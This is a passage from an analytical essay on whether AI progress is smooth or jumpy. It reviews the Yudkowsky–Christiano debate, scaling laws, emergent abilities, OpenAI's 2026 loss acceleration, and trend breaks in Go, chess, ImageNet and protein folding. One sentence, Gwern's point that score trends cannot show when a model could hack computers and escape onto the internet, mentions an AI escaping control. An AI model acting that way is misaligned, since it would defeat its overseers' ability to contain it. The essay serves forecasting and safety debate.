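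Shah gives an analogy in the replies to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If he studied physics for years and then needed abstract algebra for general relativity, he would learn it quickly because of the mathematics he already knew. His ability in algebra would jump, but his ability in physics, which he was trying to improve, would not. Similarly, intelligence could jump while reproductive success, which evolution selects for, rose gradually.

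Ngo finds Christiano's reply plausible but far from conclusive. He asks why no other animal developed much culture, by which he means language, teaching and imitation. He gives 45% to the explanation that Christiano's reply requires, that evolution didn't select for culture directly. He gives 40% to the explanation that culture is of little use without near-human thinking and social skills, and 15% to the explanation that it is too complex for other animals to acquire. Either of the last two would worry gradualists, because it would mean that some abilities become valuable or attainable only when others are in place. An AI could run into the same thresholds however carefully its developers selected for usefulness.

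Culture might have such a threshold because copying errors accumulate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the chain of copies lasts about 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, which is 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make a skill last much longer, so later generations can build on it. One person objects in a reply that some skills are easier to copy than others. Fishing may cross the threshold long before house-building, so the number of skills in circulation could still grow gradually. Ngo calls this a good point. The same kind of averaging may keep pretraining loss smooth.

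Ngo and Shah also discuss a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects their progress to be more gradual than humanity's was. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run this experiment, so we can't tell from the human case whether progress was abrupt because evolution wasn't selecting for it or because of the nature of intelligence.

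Even if evolution missed powerful changes only because it was blind, AI developers may miss some too. Ngo puts only a 30% probability on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. He notes that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He also points out that developers don't select directly for usefulness. They train on whatever they can measure and hope that the resulting skills generalise, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. Important abilities can then appear as by-products, as they did in evolution. Shah replies that the field as a whole still keeps the systems that turn out to be useful, whereas nothing in evolution was selecting for intelligence or culture.

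Yudkowsky does not think that a sharper eye for opportunities would have helped much. In his November exchange with Christiano, he imagines an investor who breeds fast cheetahs and copies any rival's successful tricks. This investor studies falcons and ignores early humans, because they are slow. Human intelligence produces nothing faster than a cheetah until there is enough of it to build cars. Christiano replies that humans are very good at breeding animals, so the investor should have wanted their help long before they could build a car. For AI, he thinks it matters whether the systems that precede AGI can help people with ordinary engineering. Language models now do a lot of that work, which supports his view in their case but does not show that an early brain-like system would be equally helpful.

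Another argument from evolution is that natural selection, which is slow, built brains that learn quickly, within a lifetime, and gradient descent might likewise create something inside a network that learns much faster than gradient descent does. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. For example, most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, whereas culture allowed humans to start keeping such knowledge. Developers can already save and copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so AI has no comparable gain to make from retaining knowledge. The human case still proves that a small change to a mind can have enormous consequences, but a single case gives no good estimate of how often developers will come across such a change.

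### How much a smooth run can settle

The steady progress since 2019 is not a reason to dismiss the pretraining-specific view, which predicts steady progress for as long as the paradigm lasts. That record would favour the view that smoothness carries over to a new paradigm only if steady progress were more likely under that view.

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.4 that AI progress is smooth everywhere, 0.3 that it is smooth only within a paradigm, and 0.3 that it is jumpy everywhere. Suppose also that the chance of seeing a smooth run within one paradigm is 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.2 under the third. To apply Bayes' rule after seeing a smooth run, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of that run under the hypothesis, which gives 0.36, 0.27 and 0.06. Dividing each by their total, 0.69, gives updated probabilities of about 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09.

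Next, suppose progress stays smooth after the field changes paradigm. If progress is smooth everywhere, the chance of this is again 0.9. If it is smooth only within a paradigm, the chance is 0.5, because a new paradigm might or might not break the trend. If it is jumpy everywhere, the chance is still 0.2.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After a smooth run | After a smooth paradigm shift as well |
|---|---|---|---|
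| Smooth everywhere | 40% | 52% | 69% |
| Smooth only within a paradigm | 30% | 39% | 29% |
| Jumpy everywhere | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The smooth run nearly eliminates the idea that AI progress is jumpy everywhere. It makes both "smooth everywhere" and "smooth only within a paradigm" more probable, but the ratio between them stays at 4 to 3, and ten more smooth years of pretraining wouldn't change it. One smooth paradigm shift would raise it to 12 to 5 in favor of "smooth everywhere".

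The smooth record since GPT-2 still provides some evidence about a new paradigm, though much less than its length suggests. Across the three hypotheses, it raises the chance that the next shift will be smooth from 57% to 68%, because "jumpy everywhere" has lost most of its weight.

A paradigm shift that broke the trend would be stronger evidence than one that did not. Starting from the probabilities after the smooth run, a jump would lower the probability of "smooth everywhere" from 52% to 16% and raise that of "smooth only within a paradigm" from 39% to 62%. The chance of the following shift being smooth would drop to 50%.

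All these numbers are illustrative. The most important is the 0.5, the chance of a smooth shift if smoothness belongs to each paradigm separately. If it were 0.8, seeing a smooth shift would barely change the probabilities, leaving "smooth everywhere" at 59% and "smooth only within a paradigm" at 39%. If it were 0.1, the same observation would move them to 89% and 7%. Anyone who holds the pretraining-specific view therefore needs to say how likely a jump is under that view. The higher that probability, the more a smooth shift counts against the view.

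### What the gradualists answer

Gradualists can reply that progress has already stayed smooth through changes of method. Christiano thinks the transformer's arrival is hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time. In his view, it helped a good deal with the tasks researchers worked on then, but the gain was not huge compared with what they were getting from larger models and other improvements. If the field adopted a new architecture without breaking its trends, perhaps it can also adopt a new learning algorithm without breaking them.

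The strength of this reply again depends on the chance of a smooth shift. The transformer kept the training signal and gradient descent, so anyone who attributes the smoothness to those features would have expected little disruption. If they put the chance of a smooth transition at 0.85 and the gradualist puts it at 0.9, the ratio rises only from 1.33 to 1.41. It would take about ten such transitions to provide as much evidence as the one smooth paradigm shift in the example.

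Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that an idea can be essential without showing up on a graph. He mentions an early technique for training deeper networks, based on restricted Boltzmann machines, and doubts that anyone could reproduce modern results without the ideas that followed from it. Christiano doubts that the technique mattered much. Gwern, like Yudkowsky, thinks progress depends on new ideas. He describes it as stacked sigmoids, one S-shaped curve on top of another, and holds that a trend continues only if the next idea arrives in time.

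Yudkowsky expects both himself and Christiano to extrapolate straight lines in the near term while such lines are available. Christiano accepts that they might have no near-term disagreement to test, but he also objects that, in that case, Yudkowsky cannot cite the events of the next few years as proof that he was right. Observed trends are not evidence for a view that predicts jumps only where no one has looked.

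That objection is fair, but it applies to gradualists too, because smooth progress in pretraining doesn't favor their view over the pretraining-specific one. It also leaves open whether the pretraining-specific view is true. Supporters of that view can earn credit by choosing a change of method and a measure in advance, and giving a probability that the trend will break.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%. Christiano first gave it less than 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking at past problems, with 4% for an AI that could solve the hardest problem of the year. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind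 reached gold-medal scores, though neither solved the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability Christiano had, which is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had warned that the trend in machine theorem-proving was too young to extrapolate well, so his miss counts for less than one on an established benchmark would. Still, the winning systems were language models trained with extensive RL, the kind of change in training that the pretraining-specific view singles out.

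## What was smooth since GPT-2, and what was not

Both sides of the 2021 debate thought language models had progressed fairly smoothly since GPT-2, but they disagreed about what to conclude from it. How smooth the progress was depends on what you measure. Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, while a benchmark score is usually the share of test questions a model gets right. The abilities people notice, such as keeping up a conversation or writing a program that runs, often have no agreed measure.

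A model can do well on one of these measures and terribly on another. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in a test text a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

### What a scaling law predicts

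The evidence for smoothness is strongest for loss as a function of compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and network size. Each tenfold increase in one of them lowers the loss by about the same percentage, as long as the other two don't hold it back. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

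L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. Under this formula, no model of any size gets below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable.

DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a network ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the compute. Its predicted loss is 1.81, and another hundredfold increase in compute brings that to 1.75. Each hundredfold increase halves the remaining distance to the floor of 1.69, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before.

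A laboratory can use such a formula to forecast the loss of a training run before paying for it, but the formula does not predict when a model will be built or what it will be able to do.

It also holds for only one training method. The start-up Magic fitted a scaling law to its own method and compared it with the best open models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, with about a fiftieth of the compute. On private code, both models reached a loss of 0.202 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits up text. A scaling law fitted to DeepSeek's runs would have predicted DeepSeek's next run, but not that another company would reach the same loss for about half a million dollars.

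Keeping the trend lines straight also took work. Patel and Han argue that better network designs since 2019 were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters of chips grew, training kept breaking down because memory ran out or because the corrections that gradient descent makes exploded or shrank to nothing. Researchers had to fix each problem before the next increase in scale. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots 231 language models by date and size, and finds it unclear from the plot how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from efficiency. A smooth trend over the years therefore depends on growing budgets and a supply of new fixes, neither of which is explained by a scaling law.

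### Barnett's graph and Gwern's reply

In online comments on the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate in November 2021, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to test language models. The last dip on the graph was GPT-3. Barnett accepted that it broke the trend, but only by one or two years of ordinary progress, which he did not find very impressive. He suggested that OpenAI might have got two years ahead because it saw a chance to put far more compute into a language model than anyone else.

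Gwern answered that GPT-3's impact came from its ability to do tasks nobody had trained it for and had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. On his account, a model scoring 0.95 bits per character was a laughable toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, and nobody could have predicted this from the scores alone. He added that extrapolating the trend could not show when models would solve well-known tests of common sense, how much customers would pay for another 0.01 of improvement, or at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet.

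He also offered an explanation for the curve's smoothness. He said progress on individual tasks was wildly jumpy, but he believed that hundreds or thousands of his "stacked sigmoids" averaged out in the overall curve. He pointed to Go as an example of a trend that had needed a new idea. One could draw AlphaGo onto the rising line of earlier programs, but those programs relied on tree search alone and their progress had stagnated, and the line continued because DeepMind had found something new.

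Later research found abrupt changes underneath the smooth average. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, by Chang, Tu and Bergen, tracked the loss on a million pieces of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The loss on an individual piece often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. This fits Gwern's picture at the level of single words, but it is weaker evidence about whole abilities. An ability such as arithmetic involves many words, so the sudden changes might average out there too.

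Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He suspected gradualists of equivocating by pointing to smooth underlying trends while visible abilities jumped, and then promising that AGI's visible effects would be gradual. He said that knowing brain size had followed a smooth trend for a million years wouldn't help us predict when humans would land on the Moon.

Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or performance on any current benchmark. Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones, but Christiano would be sceptical if he could not propose any. Barnett similarly asked for a specific jump to bet on. He mentioned a Google paper in which a chatbot's human ratings for sensible and specific answers rose almost linearly as its perplexity fell. He found it a bit suspicious that the smooth things were always easy to measure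 and the jumpy ones hard.

Revenue did not settle the question. One commenter observed that revenue from a new kind of language model stays at zero for a long time and then suddenly rises, and that the Penn Treebank trend could not have been used to predict when. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point, and that growth afterwards is usually smooth. The commenter thought this missed the interesting part, and gave the example of the value of horses, which would follow mostly smooth trends over history but is best understood by looking at where those trends start and stop, with the taming of the horse, the stirrup and the motor car.

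An ability that nobody predicted didn't necessarily arrive suddenly. Gwern showed that people could not read GPT-3's abilities off a loss curve. Barnett was right that this doesn't establish a jump in those abilities, particularly since hardly anyone, gradualist or not, had written down a forecast that GPT-3 then contradicted. But the failure to predict is still a problem for gradualists who hope to be warned, because a smooth loss curve gives little notice of dangerous abilities if nobody can tell where on it they will start to emerge, even if they emerge gradually.

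Public attention can also jump without a jump in ability. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Gwern recalls that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper because the benchmark gains looked moderate for a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Half a year later, the model's writing samples had been impressing people for months, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along. Gwern also predicted in the essay that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT proved that wrong within months. Public use jumped enormously, although Gwern describes ChatGPT in a later note as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular it would be.

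### Were emergent abilities real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described the jumps as emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted scores against training compute for several families of models. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training (13 billion parameters), then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same, but only at about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters), so the size at which arithmetic appeared in one family was a poor guide to the size in another.

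Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that the sharpness came mostly from the scoring. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is correct, the score behaves like the reward in the 20-step task described earlier, rising from 8% to 77% as accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 95%. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They were also able to produce "emergent" abilities in image networks just by choosing a harsh enough score.

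That explains many of the cases, though probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, regardless of how large they were or how much data they were trained on. On some tasks, however, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained even with a continuous score.

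Gwern's 2022 essay gives one possible reason why a model's loss can fall smoothly while its reasoning barely improves. Memorising facts can lower the loss a lot because facts help with many predictions, but reasoning only rarely improves the prediction of the next word. Training therefore does little to develop reasoning until the easier gains have run out.

Schaeffer's result is mainly useful to forecasters. If accuracy per digit rises steadily, someone who measures it can anticipate that models will learn arithmetic. The result is less useful to the people using a model, who need the whole sum to be right. Developers also increase scale in large steps. One of the 2021 commenters pointed out that a model can therefore land halfway up a steep curve when its predecessor was still at the bottom, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic. The curve against compute may be continuous, but the public sees only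 the few points on it that companies choose to release.

### Forecasting scores from loss

Newer work suggests that loss is a decent guide to benchmark scores for models that have only been pretrained. Kaplan writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but is struck by how well it still tracks real-world performance. Patel and Han combined each year's data with each year's recipe and found that benchmark scores also behaved fairly regularly. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in a combined score on ten benchmarks, though the scores were noisier than loss would have been.

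After RL, pretraining loss is no longer a reliable guide to capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated during that period. Someone in 2023 who knew the future loss figures exactly and used them to forecast benchmark scores would have expected almost no progress.

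OpenAI now attaches some abilities to particular values of the loss. The figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises them, are these:

| Loss on OpenAI's test set | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

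The first three rows are descriptions after the fact. Yudkowsky's reaction, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, was that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on this scale. Gwern made the same complaint in 2021 with older numbers. The last row is a forecast, but it will be hard to prove wrong because "transformative" covers so many possible abilities. Pachocki's post acknowledges the difficulty. According to Larsen and colleagues, it lists detachment from evaluations that people could act on among the weaknesses of perplexity as a basis for safety limits.

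The choice of scale for the vertical axis is also a problem for nearly every graph in this debate. The online essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% to 88%. The steps are equal in that each multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the person didn't necessarily gain the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The essay makes the same objection to loss, Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons. Choosing a different scale can turn an acceleration into a straight line, so whether progress looks smooth, in the sense of straight, depends partly on the scale. The objection has less force against a sharp break in a previously regular series, which remains visible on most reasonable scales.

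### The acceleration of 2026

Even on a single scale, the slope of OpenAI's loss has changed. The two-segment fit described earlier is about seven times as steep after February 2026 as before. It uses OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain excluded an unreleased internal model from the fit.

The earlier segment was not very smooth. Its slow average rate of 0.022 a year combines a large drop with a long plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. At the average rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The loss then stayed flat until GPT-5.2, except at GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

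Part of the plateau could be an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is a program that splits a text into pieces before a model reads it. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 pieces and the new one into 900. A model whose total loss on the file is 910 then averages 0.91 per piece with the old tokenizer and 1.01 with the new one, though it predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, real progress around 2024 may be missing from the graph. But a tokenizer change in 2024 would not explain a steep fall among models released two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artefact possible but doubts it.

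The most detailed explanation for the bend comes from the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while it kept doing research and buying chips. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have been able to train several larger models in quick succession. The timing is about right, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and five or six months seem to have passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the null hypothesis that any more exciting explanation has to improve on.

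This explanation is plausible, and similar ones have come up before in this debate. Christiano had warned that progress would be abrupt if something kept people from using improvements and then stopped doing so. Larsen and colleagues expect the same from a limit on perplexity, because companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. In OpenAI's case, one company's trouble with its training runs may have been enough to change the trend without any such rule.

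The rival explanation, that AI is helping with the research, has larger consequences. Pachocki says an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027, and Lorica reports that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. If AI already accounts for a good part of the 2026 acceleration, the loss should keep falling fast, perhaps faster, whereas if gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. We could learn something sooner from the graph Raschka would like to see, with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same scaling curve as the old ones, OpenAI's progress came mostly from more compute. If they lie well below it, the methods improved, though the graph wouldn't show whether people or AI improved them.

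On the definitions used here, the acceleration is a change of slope. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend, less than half of what AI Impacts would call a substantial jump, and the fall was spread over several models from GPT-5.3 onwards. The acceleration looks smaller still against a different baseline. If the loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, well below the 0.76 that OpenAI associates with groundbreaking mathematics. By that measure OpenAI was still behind the trend, but two models are far too few to establish such a trend, and scaling laws give reason to expect a slowdown.

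Whichever baseline one prefers, the bend is a problem for anyone who uses the pace of progress over time to argue about paradigms. The models on both sides of it came from scaled pretraining, the method that is supposed to have made progress steady. Those who credit pretraining for the smoothness can still argue that loss falls smoothly with compute for a given recipe, and gradualists can still argue that no single model leapt far ahead of the last. But a forecast made in January 2026 by extending OpenAI's trend would have proved off by years within months, even though the paradigm had not changed.

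## Whether earlier changes of method in AI broke the trend

AI researchers have switched methods outright several times since 2012. In a few fields, records from before the switch go back far enough to show where the old trend was heading.

### Go

Go players measure strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player may start with on the board, or in Elo ratings, which chess also uses. The gap between two Elo ratings gives an expected score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.

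When Grace (2013) collected the records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven from year to year. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point didn't change for three years. The trend had continued through one change of method. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new kind of tree search let programmers use the extra power.

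DeepMind then combined tree search with deep neural networks. Its AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, followed in October 2017.

In 2021, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a sudden leap, and Christiano tried to measure the leap in handicap stones. He found that the first AlphaGo was roughly on trend. The best programs of 2012 had played like amateurs of the fourth or fifth dan (a grade of skill), and the version that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra hardware. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more. Christiano initially estimated that the final system was five or six years ahead of the trend.

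He got a larger number when he redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's ratings placed the final system about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and he put the earlier rate of progress at 200 points a year. That makes 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware the system used during play. He also adjusted for self-play, which tends to exaggerate rating gaps at the top, and arrived at seven to nine years. In a later edit, he said his overall best guess was about 10 years and agreed that this was a lot more than 5.

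The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. DeepMind counted one stone as 230 Elo points, so if the trend were a stone a year, AlphaGo Zero would be nine years ahead before any deductions. The hardware deduction is easier to check. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, with diminishing returns, so matching two years of progress would take at least sixteen times the computing power.

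The self-play problem is harder to correct for. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, a score that fits a gap of 1,000 Elo points about as well as a gap of 1,500. DeepMind had to chain ratings through intermediate programs, many of them closely related and with similar weaknesses.

The ratings of individual versions show when the break happened. The table takes its ratings from a chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), except for the last row, which uses the more exact figure in *truth from zero* (2017). The 2012 starting point is Crazy Stone, a leading program before AlphaGo. This choice fits Christiano's gap of 3,200.

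| Program | Date | Elo rating | Progress since the row above, at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 | 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,100 | 6 years |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,700 | 3 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,800 | 5.5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 2 years |

The first AlphaGo, the prototype of the new method, was only two or three years ahead of the old trend. Most of the break came in the next two years, when DeepMind made more progress than the old trend would have produced in ten. More hardware during play can't explain those later gains, since the first version used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while the last two ran on four of Google's specialised chips.

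Yudkowsky objected to measuring playing strength in stones. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that anyone who converted to stones might have searched in hindsight for a scale on which events looked predictable. He also suspected that stones compress differences at the top, and said he wouldn't have been shocked if even a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, the one that a stone makes between amateurs, and that the trend he had used came from a report written before AlphaGo. That answers the objection about hindsight, but Christiano's estimate nearly doubled when he switched to Elo, so Yudkowsky was right that the measure mattered.

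Christiano's main defence was that Go had been neglected until then. Grace's survey supports this. It lists most of the leading programs as the work of one person, a pair or a university group. DeepMind put far more engineering into its prototype than anyone had put into an earlier Go program.

Christiano also predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about a similar case, AlphaGo Zero. He would say that it was not really above the trend for deep learning, if one extended that trend backwards. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody had been plotting such a trend at the time. Christiano would reply that nobody plotted it because neural networks had played worse than conventional programs until about two years earlier, and the potential gain was too small to justify a big effort. This may well be correct, but it is bad news for anyone hoping for advance warning. By this account, a method went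 from worse than the established one to ten years ahead of it in about two years, and only people following a line of research that did not yet win games could have seen it coming.

### Chess

Far more people had worked on chess. According to Grace, chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of the gain came from hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018 in the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard machines. The biggest jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead just as the testers moved to faster computers. Other rating lists also jumped without changing their hardware, so Rybka must account for part of the gain. Rybka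 was a conventional program, so the largest jump in the chess record came without a change of method.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) brought neural networks to chess with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that starts with only the rules of a game. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's chips and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match between them, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

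With draws counting half, the score was 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. That is two years of progress at 50 points a year, but the opponent was the previous year's champion, so the jump put the program about one year ahead of the trend. Draws hide some of the difference in strength. Silver and colleagues note that they compress the Elo scale, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as many experts believe, even a perfect program could not score much higher against a strong opponent.

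Stockfish's volunteer developers took up neural networks in August 2020. They kept the conventional search and replaced only the function that judges positions, which experts had designed and tuned by hand. Its replacement was a small network, an idea that came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes tests in which the network added between 89 and 93 Elo points. The next full release was some 130 points stronger than the previous one, which had come out about eight months earlier, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

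The Stockfish team called the neural change a jump in strength. The change put the new release about one year ahead of a trend of 80 points a year, or about two years ahead at the older rate of 50. The rate of 80 is a five-year average from the team's notes for version 14, and it includes the gain from that change. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), the chess programmer Larry Kaufman guesses that the old version would have had to run three to four times as fast to keep up.

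Stockfish's developers also drew directly on the new method. For version 14, they trained their network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Within a few years, the established program had gained much of the new method's advantage, and the trend in chess ratings continued much as before. Gradualists expect this to happen in a crowded field, and chess is probably their best example.

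### Image recognition

Christiano regarded AlexNet as deep learning's Wright Flyer moment, but the record before it is too short to show much about whether it broke a trend. The contest it won in 2012, on a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, had been running for only two years. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012.

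AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* fits a straight line to the two earlier data points on three different scales. AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead using the logarithm of the error, and six years ahead using the reciprocal. A straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show which scale is right. The AlexNet team also entered a version trained on additional images that reduced the error to 15.3%, which raises the largest estimate to about seven years.

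After AlexNet, the winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. That is a fall of about 40% a year, compared with less than 10% between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet therefore began a period of faster progress, and this change of slope was bigger than the initial jump. A forecast that treated 2012 as a lucky year and assumed a return to the old rate would have been further off with each contest.

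Researchers had used networks similar to AlexNet's to read handwritten digits in the 1990s. In 2012, AlexNet applied the approach to a much larger set of images and was trained on graphics cards, which made a bigger network practical. Its small team also beat a larger field. Christiano accepted this, but expected later wins of this kind to keep shrinking as the field grew.

### Protein folding

DeepMind's AlphaFold is harder for gradualists to explain. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well teams can predict the shapes from the chains. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the protein a team placed correctly. Scientists consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

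In CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, the winning team's median score on the hardest proteins barely changed in the ten years to 2016, when it was about 40. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 at CASP13 in 2018, and the redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored 87 at CASP14 in 2020.

The jump is almost impossible to convert into years of progress because the earlier trend was so flat. If the score was barely rising before 2018, a gain of nearly 20 points equals many decades of progress, or infinitely many if the score wasn't rising at all. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi used the more recent pace of improvement and judged that the 2018 result represented about two contests' worth of progress in one, which would put it two years ahead. AlphaFold then gained about 29 points in the two years to 2020, which put it only about a year ahead of the pace set by its gain of nearly 20 in the previous two. But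 that comparison is a poor measure of how surprising the 2020 result was, because its baseline already includes the first break from the trend.

Christiano accepted that protein folding counted against his view, though not by much, and said he was unsure how many people had really worked on the earlier methods. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had assigned about 20 deep-learning researchers to a problem that only one to three less impressive researchers had worked on before. He doubted that the smaller group could have come close even with a thousand times the compute.

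Compute seems to have mattered less here than in Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on hardware modest by the standards of large AI models at the time. A group at the University of Washington, which had seen DeepMind's outline of the system, came fairly close to its accuracy within about eight months. As Yudkowsky said of a similar effort, it is much easier to repeat what somebody has already done. The speed of the copying suggests that the advance depended more on an idea, and a team able to carry it out, than on years of accumulated labour.

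Whether the field was neglected is also debatable. Roughly a hundred groups entered the 2020 contest, and biologists had worked on the problem for half a century, but few of them were experts in deep learning. A field can have many researchers but very few using a particular method, so counting everyone working towards the same goal may give false reassurance.

### Atari

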